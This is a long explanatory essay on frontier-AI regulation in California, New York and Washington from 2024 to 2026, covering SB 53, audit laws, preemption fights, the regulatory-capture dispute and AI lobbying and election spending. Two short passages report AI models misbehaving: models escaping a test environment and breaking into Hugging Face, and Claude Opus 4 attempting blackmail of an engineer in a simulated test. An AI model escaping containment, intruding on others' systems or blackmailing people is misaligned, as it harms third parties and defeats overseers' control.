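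That is a good argument for disclosure. But a year earlier Amodei had told Newsom that transparency was not enough, because companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. He also wanted liability or some other hard incentive, and SB 53 contains little of either. A company may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pledge to pause development in 2026.

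### OpenAI turns around

In August 2025, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks* (Lehane, 2025), asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI was about to sign the code and had already agreed to work with CAISI. Lehane argued that federal testers had access to sensitive information and security expertise that no state could match. When OpenAI published the letter, it warned that the 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules (OpenAI, 2025).

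Lehane was probably right about the testers, but his proposal would have let a company satisfy a binding law by joining a voluntary arrangement, whatever that arrangement required. The legislature wrote a stricter version of the idea into SB 53. A developer may follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's only if the state finds them at least roughly as strict. If a developer chooses this option, breaking the federal rules counts as breaking state law.

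When Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a path toward harmonization with the federal government, "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Eleven months later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request came a month after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

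The break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody, the developer generally has to report it only if the damage is catastrophic, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI was therefore asking for a rule that addressed its own accident, and it had better evidence for that request than for anything it had told legislators in 2023.

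Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" against newer competitors. OpenAI had already paid for much of the engineering, which supports his point. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the stricter rules would mostly burden OpenAI's large rivals unless California also lowered that threshold. Kimura thought the rules might be necessary as well as useful to OpenAI.

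### New York, Illinois and the audit laws

New York took much the same path as California, but in a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to SB 53 before signing it in December, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. She kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had called too short in California, but Anthropic still supported the act. OpenAI also welcomed it but repeated that it wanted a national standard.

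Illinois's SB 315 centers on an annual audit, which SB 53 does not require. OpenAI endorsed the bill's mandatory outside audits, a duty that SB 1047 had also contained. In 2024 Kwon objected to a state imposing such rules at all, but he never attacked the audits themselves. By 2026 OpenAI had dropped that objection, at least until Congress acted.

California returned to audits in September 2026 with two bills. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations may assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Nair described SB 813 as mandating independent risk assessments, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a way to qualify auditors who can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. The committee's description is closer to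 setting standards for auditors than to requiring anyone to hire them. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them. Because the bills were already on his desk, officials could learn little from the endorsement about what the company would give up to get them passed. OpenAI's support in Illinois and its August request to toughen SB 53 are better evidence that it changed its mind.

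| Bill | Main duty | Developers' positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; annual audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic leaned in favor after amendments | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI lobbied against it, then in 2026 asked for stricter rules | Signed, September 2025 |
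| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety procedures; report incidents within 72 hours | Anthropic supported; OpenAI welcomed the final version | Signed, December 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Standards for independent assessment of AI systems | OpenAI endorsed | Signed, September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence | OpenAI endorsed | Signed, September 2026 |

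By then California was also Anthropic's customer. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) presented their June 2026 partnership as part of Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government. A governor whose agencies depend on a company has some reason to regulate it leniently. SB 53 reduces that risk a little by leaving fines to the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor.

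### Washington tries to stop the states

Republicans in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI before most of it had passed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states could avoid it by giving up the funds, and then discussed shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

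Once senators had to vote openly, almost none supported preempting state laws without putting something in their place. Amodei had argued publicly against the moratorium, but the 99 senators who voted against it did not necessarily share his fears. They could have rejected it because it threatened state laws on child safety, the imitation of musicians' voices or catastrophic risk, or because it offered no federal rules to replace them.

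Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had those laws, and asked for a draft of a federal law that would preempt state laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. But the order made it riskier for states to pass more AI laws.

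Some members of Congress wanted to regulate first. The day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of accidents. But Congress had passed no federal framework by September 2026, and California's legislators used this to justify state legislation. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess the dangers (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill*). Newsom wanted "sustained action from every level of government" (quoted in MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

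### One national rule or many state laws

The best argument for a national rule is that a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly train a different one for each state. If California forbade a model's release, people in Texas would probably lose it too, despite having no vote in California. National security strengthens the argument, because federal agencies hold the classified information needed to test whether a model really helps with a weapon, and fifty states cannot each hire the few people who understand such tests. Different rules also cost money, even when each is reasonable. A developer that has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California needs two procedures and two sets of lawyers, which is hardest for the smallest companies covered to afford.

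This argument applies fully to a law like SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, but much less to the laws that states passed. A developer can write one safety framework that satisfies both California and New York, and can meet both states' deadlines by following the shorter one. OpenAI's figure of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of this burden, because it includes proposals on every aspect of AI, and only a handful of laws deal with catastrophic risk.

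The states can point out that the choice since 2023 has mostly been between state law and no law. The one binding federal duty, Biden's reporting requirement, lasted less than 15 months. States can also try out rules that Congress may later copy or avoid. After its first attempt failed, California passed a milder law, and New York then adopted much of it. State laws therefore seem to be converging rather than forming a patchwork, though that might not last if many more states joined in.

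The states do not oppose uniform rules in themselves. SB 53 overrides any law on catastrophic AI risk that a California city or county adopted after the start of 2025, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Wiener and his colleagues evidently accepted that one government should set these rules, as long as that government actually regulates the risk.

The hard question is therefore whether the federal law sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A floor would leave some variation between states. A ceiling would give developers one rulebook, but if it proved too weak, no state could strengthen it while Congress took years to return to the subject. A company that fears catastrophe should worry about that more than about duplicate paperwork. Anthropic wants a federal law to displace state laws only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.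 That condition fits the company's warnings better than OpenAI's 2025 request to let voluntary agreements replace state law.

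## The charge of fear-mongering and regulatory capture, from 2025

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of using fear to get AI regulated. He was responding to a speech by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, Clark compared humanity to a child who fears the shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that they really are creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" of systems that their makers did not fully understand and that had begun to write parts of their successors' software.

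Clark's requests were milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on employment, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take for a strategy. Some of his imagery also went beyond his evidence. He said he was sure that AI was "coming to life" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. In a preamble, he made the more defensible claim that nobody can fully explain or predict such behavior, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

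Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. This claim exaggerates Anthropic's influence, since state legislators and the 99 senators who rejected the moratorium had their own reasons.

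Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied at length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on and mentioned a $200 million agreement with the military. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium, and that it still preferred a national standard. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that it had tens of thousands of startups as customers.

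Several people who took sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, runs the rival company xAI. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" (2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He based this on his long experience of weighing corporate claims, a basis readers cannot check.

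### What Sacks had conceded in May

Sacks had made a longer and more careful case five months earlier in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025), an episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He said Anthropic had a pattern of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. He called the risks that AI might grow beyond human control or cause widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said people had hyped them far beyond the evidence.

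Sacks gave two main examples. One was Anthropic's warning about biological weapons, which he said rested on a sample of Claude's output that was later "discredited". He didn't say who had discredited it, so his rebuttal was as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's unpublished study. The other was a prediction that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years. Amodei had actually said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That is still a bold forecast, and even *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a hostile reply to Sacks on the forum LessWrong, called it too aggressive.

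Sacks also described a network linking Anthropic to effective altruism and the Biden administration. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had supplied money and ideas to many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed much of that money, was married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Anthropic had also hired officials who had worked on AI under Biden, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Fortune (2025) reported that by November Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex".

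These ties are real, and officials should know about them when an apparently independent group backs Anthropic's position. But the ties also suggest that Anthropic's founders belong to a community that believes in the danger, so the founders are less likely to have invented the fear to sell software. Another host suggested that Anthropic believed in the danger only while raising money. According to an automatic transcript, Sacks answered that he thought they believed it all the time but perhaps timed their press releases. The LessWrong reply objected that Anthropic had just finished a funding round when Amodei spoke about jobs.

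### Stigler's theory, and the bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, at the expense of the public or their rivals. The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. A few firms each gain a lot from such rules, so they have reason to organize, while the millions of customers who bear the cost each lose too little to fight back.

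One of Stigler's tests concerned American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances, the routes on which trucks competed with them best. The states could still defend the limits as a way to protect roads.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules attract sincere supporters. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because they closed legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws, so the bootleggers could benefit without arguing for them in public. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even speak to each other. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the phrase to AI in 2023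 and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

Neither theory requires anyone to lie. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, but acknowledges that capture need not be corrupt. A company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger if it believes in the danger and expects to profit from the rules.

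### The charge as an argument

Sacks never set out his reasoning step by step, but the charge seems to need three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules that Anthropic wants would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
2. Anthropic knows this and asks for the rules for that reason.
3. Its warnings go beyond the evidence.
4. Officials should therefore discount the warnings and refuse the rules.

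### Do the rules cost rivals more?

SB 53 mostly does not burden startups, because of its $500 million revenue threshold. Relative to revenue, the burden is greatest for companies just above that threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of the revenue of a company that had just crossed the threshold, but about 0.14% of Anthropic's, whose sales were running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. The share would be even smaller for Google, so the law does little to help Anthropic against its largest competitor.

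Startups might also suffer indirectly, because many of them build products on larger companies' models, which regulation could delay or make more expensive. Amodei replied that by harming startups, Anthropic would be hurting its own customers. This gives startups some protection, but a supplier that values its customers may still prefer that they have fewer suppliers to choose from.

The charge is stronger against Anthropic's proposals of 2026. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and most penalties that would apply before harm occurred, the opposite of what a company seeking barriers to entry would normally want. By June 2026 it was asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. That is much closer to the control over entry that Stigler described, because a challenger's new model might wait for approval while established companies kept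 selling their existing ones. Sacks, who had left the White House, made this point when he called a proposed industry regulator a "DMV for AI", in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker.

The industry's history partly supports Anthropic. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. But few of those companies described their own products as a danger to humanity, so their record may be a poor guide to what Anthropic will do.

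### Is that why Anthropic wants them?

There is little direct evidence of motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker, citing people he trusted but did not name, said on the All-In podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Even if Amodei did say this, it shows only that he expected extraordinary success, which he might expect with or without regulation.

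Anthropic's conduct would be better evidence if its safety reasons and its commercial interests pointed in different directions. They often don't.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict controls on chip exports "crucial" for American leadership in AI. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself and that selling them to Chinese data centers could help its military catch up. If he is right, anyone worried about dangerous AI in the hands of a hostile government should support the controls. But the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has no chip sales to lose.

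Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, opposes the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred China to develop its own chips. Sacks likewise said on All-In that the country whose technology the most people use will win, and that Biden's limits on exports had pushed the Gulf states toward China. These are serious arguments about strategy, and they also serve Nvidia's interest in selling more chips. Officials cannot tell from either company's position whether it believes what it says.

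Sacks's explanation of the chip controls also fits poorly with his October charge of regulatory capture. In May he said the people behind the controls were really effective altruists who feared the spread of computing power and had rebranded themselves as China hawks. He therefore presented fear of AI as the hidden motive in May and as cover for a commercial motive in October.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, raise the same difficulty. In July 2026 Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026). Caution has a good safety rationale, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Anthropic also has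 a good commercial reason for it, because customers can use free models instead of Claude. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in the Blaze, argued that Anthropic depends on keeping its models "closed, proprietary, and expensive".

Google and OpenAI also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet they signed the letter, so an interest in closed models cannot fully explain why Anthropic did not. But unlike Anthropic, both had also published open-weight models, which gave them a reason to oppose restrictions. Declining to sign a letter against restrictions is also very different from asking for a ban.

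Anthropic's actions are better evidence of its motives when they hurt its own business and put no burden on competitors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and that this cost it significant revenue in the short term. This restriction binds only Anthropic, so it cannot be regulatory capture. The strength of this evidence is harder to judge, because Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue and because the restriction may also benefit Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude's abilities.

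Opposing the moratorium on state laws also hurt Anthropic politically. According to the LessWrong reply, it was hard to see how antagonizing the Trump administration was good business, and a feud would help OpenAI. Albergotti had suggested that looking principled might help Anthropic recruit researchers, and that a later president might be friendlier. Both are possible benefits, but a company that cared only about revenue could have stayed quiet, as most of Anthropic's competitors did about SB 53. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had reasons beyond money for wanting state regulation. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives for requesting stronger rules in 2026, when it was a much larger company with more to protect.

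### Do the warnings go beyond the evidence?

Sacks supported this premise by pointing to the market. According to Fortune, he argued in August 2025 that "doomers" had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave every competitor behind, but that the leading models were clustering around similar performance. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicted that a single company would suddenly pull ahead, but it doesn't address whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. If one model can, clustering means that several companies will soon sell models that can too.

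The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a better case against the warnings, without any theory about the companies' motives. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argues that keeping control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. If that is right, Amodei and Clark are sincere but mistaken. Albergotti saw a similar divide. He pointed out that AI still failed at simple tasks, which suggested that people would have to supervise it for a long time, while Clark worried about what would happen once AI could improve itself.

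Clark and Amodei were mostly warning about future systems, so their claims had to go beyond what existing models could do. It is fair to judge them on whether they had good reason for any probability or date they gave. Amodei's forecast on jobs had a date but little published support, and Clark's speech gave neither a probability nor a date. It is reasonable to call parts of both "hyped", but showing that they exaggerated the risks does not establish how large those risks are.

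Wilcox also argued that Anthropic had no business lecturing others about responsible AI, because Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an extreme simulated test. But Anthropic had published that result itself. The result reflects badly on the company's products, but it also supports its warnings. An artificial test is still weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

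Critics who are more worried about AI than Sacks is also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quoted, accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but argued that by building AI they made it seem acceptable for others to do the same. Shapira thinks the company makes the danger look more manageable than it is, whereas Sacks thinks the company exaggerates it.

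### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all three premises were true, they would justify discounting the warnings but not rejecting the rules. Closing liquor shops on Sundays, for example, may reduce drunkenness no matter who wanted them closed. A rule that burdens rivals can also be worth having if the danger is large enough, and a legislature can often reduce the unfairness by redrafting it.

Sacks has better reasons to oppose the rules than the charge of regulatory capture, and they don't depend on Anthropic's motives. He told the All-In podcast that China had perhaps a 30% chance of winning the AI race, that AI was probably much less likely to escape human control, and that regulation to reduce the risk of escape could increase the risk of China winning. He also thought the greatest dystopian danger was a government using AI to control its citizens. But his probabilities are guesses,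 and losing a race to China might be much less terrible than losing control of AI.

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) raised a similar objection. Regulators have studied aircraft and medicines for decades, it argued, but Amodei himself admits that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, and the government almost certainly understands no more. This is a strong argument against detailed safety standards but a weaker one against outside testing and disclosure, which can help officials learn about the models.

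### Capture in the other direction

Industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them altogether, and researchers have worried about this at least as much. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. These findings are the opinions of a small group of specialists and don't measure how often companies succeeded.

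The term "agenda-setting" could describe Anthropic's warnings as well as its opponents' talk of a race with China. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to both because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who recognize their own ignorance turn for help to the companies they are supposed to regulate.

One way to look for regulatory capture is to examine the evidence companies submit to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then removed very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary documents, leaving 2,664. They used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. For comments of equal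 length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law. One theory of capture predicts the opposite, because it holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of capturing AI policy, but companies also meet officials privately, hire former ones and publish essays. The study counts citations without measuring whether they changed any rule, and it covers only requests to which an agency eventually responded. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes Sacks's charge, which was about frightening the public and the states. Tran and colleagues also review earlier work on federal rules in general, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on the final text.

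They also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. Companies can therefore use safety claims to weaken laws as well as to demand them. OpenAI seems to have tried this in its August 2025 letter, which asked California to accept voluntary agreements in place of the state's own requirements.

Sacks's opponents accused him of regulatory capture in turn. Gizmodo found his complaints about capture unconvincing because he seemed to benefit from it himself. He was a venture capitalist in charge of AI policy, and the moratorium that the administration favored would have protected the kind of companies he had invested in. This objection has the same weakness as his own, since an investor in AI can sincerely believe that regulation would give China the lead.

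The laws that states had passed by the end of 2025 fit the theory of weak rules somewhat better than the theory of a moat, because writing existing practice into law does little to keep anyone out. But as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, a rule that matches a group's preferences doesn't by itself prove regulatory capture. California's legislators may have settled for a modest law because Newsom had vetoed a stronger one, or because they agreed with him.

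## Lobbying and election money, 2025 to the November 2026 midterms

A company that lobbies the US federal government must report each quarter how much it spent, which bills and subjects it raised, and which parts of the government it contacted. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic lobbied between July and September 2026 on subjects including AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls, and a bill to make data-center developers pay the centers' electricity costs. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for information sharing.

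These reports give an incomplete picture of lobbying. A company can list a bill without saying whether it supports it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the sum a company spent doesn't show that it got what it wanted. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) adds that many organizations probably report AI lobbying under related labels, such as "energy infrastructure". The reports also don't cover contacts with state legislatures, which have passed most of the binding rules on frontier AI.

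Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Google | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 6.5 (to June) |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 |

Meta's figures for 2023 and 2024 and Google's for 2024 come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The 2025 figures for Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026), and Google's is Bloomberg's figure, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The last column adds up quarterly filings, mainly from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones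 en lobby en Washington* (2026). The early figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's for 2023, are the least reliable because they come from PowerMap (2026), which mislabels Meta's 2025 total as its 2024 total.

Trackers also count lobbying spending differently. Issue One puts 2025 spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $16.6 million, well above Bloomberg's figure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for July to September 2026, although the companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

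Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years combined, but Meta spent more than three times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's total is a poor measure of its safety advocacy. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company also lobbied on Defense Department procurement and AI in health care, and that in June it was rushing to negotiate over export controls on its own models.

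### Leading the Future, Public First and Meta

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs that wants Congress to set light national rules for AI in place of state laws. Its largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the network as copying the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which was to raise a very large fund, help friendly candidates in both parties, and punish those who want strict rules. The network's affiliate Think Big handles Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission handles Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, buys policy advertisements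 and does not have to name its donors.

Public First Action and its affiliated super PACs support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

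Meta set up its own committees and focused on state elections. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a committee for California, according to Freeman's (2026) *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes two more committees, one for each party, and suggests that Meta was worried about a patchwork of state laws.

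Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million. The New York Times first reported the refunds in October 2026. According to the Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. Meta called these "adjustments" and would not explain them. It may have decided that its money was hurting its candidates, or that it had given more than it needed.

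The sums that these groups announced are much larger than the sums they spent:

| Group | Money announced or raised | Money spent | Money cancelled or refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million, by its own account | At least $54 million | Brockman cancelled a planned gift of $25 million |
| Public First | $80 million raised | Over $63 million, by its own account | None reported |
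| Meta's committees | $65 million received | No full total available | $25 million refunded to Meta |

Some of the $140 million may have been promised rather than received. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network said it had "raised" this much, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published after the election, called the money "committed". HR NEWS notes that when the network was claiming $125 million, its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly.

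Public First spent more on elections than its rival network, Leading the Future, while Meta and Google greatly outspent Anthropic on lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That isn't true of the two networks' election spending. It is closer to the truth for lobbying, although the filings don't separate lobbying against regulation from other lobbying.

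### Alex Bores and three other candidates

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state assemblyman, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. Everything-PR's *AI's $27M Super PAC War in NY-12* (2026) instead counts about $19 million in support from groups with ties to Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher and blamed AI "oligarchs".

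His side of the AI fight had about twice as much money and still lost. The attacks may have cost him votes, and the support may have won him some or made him look like one company's candidate. The result alone doesn't show what effect the spending had, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had spent money on the race. After OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's part in the race, he backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million.

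Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws won U.S. House seats in November with Public First's help. Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. Their victories show that a candidate can campaign for AI regulation and win, but Democrats did well across the country, so the wins may not be due to their support for regulation or Public First's money.

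Leading the Future had its most surprising defeat in South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost with 46.5% of the vote.

### What the win counts mean

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the count. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more effective. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

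A political group can back many winners without changing any results. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have a 25% chance. It can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who received no money from the group.

The ads make it even harder to treat the results as verdicts on AI policy. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) found the networks' ads remarkably generic, and the committees behind them had names like "Jobs and Democracy PAC". A voter could respond to such an ad without knowing that someone had paid for it because of AI policy.

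Campaign spending can also influence politicians without changing who wins. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of supporting AI rules. A member of Congress who sees $8 million spent against Bores might avoid the subject. But after the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

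### What voters said, and who will run Congress

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation reported exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. HR NEWS noted that earlier polls had found voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. That can be consistent with the 56% figure, because people who put prices or health care first may still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly.

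The exit-poll question also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, noise or water use. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. Someone who votes against a data center isn't necessarily worried about biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, and may not see Anthropic, which needs data centers, as an ally. The election is much stronger evidence that AI companies are unpopular than that the public believes their warnings.

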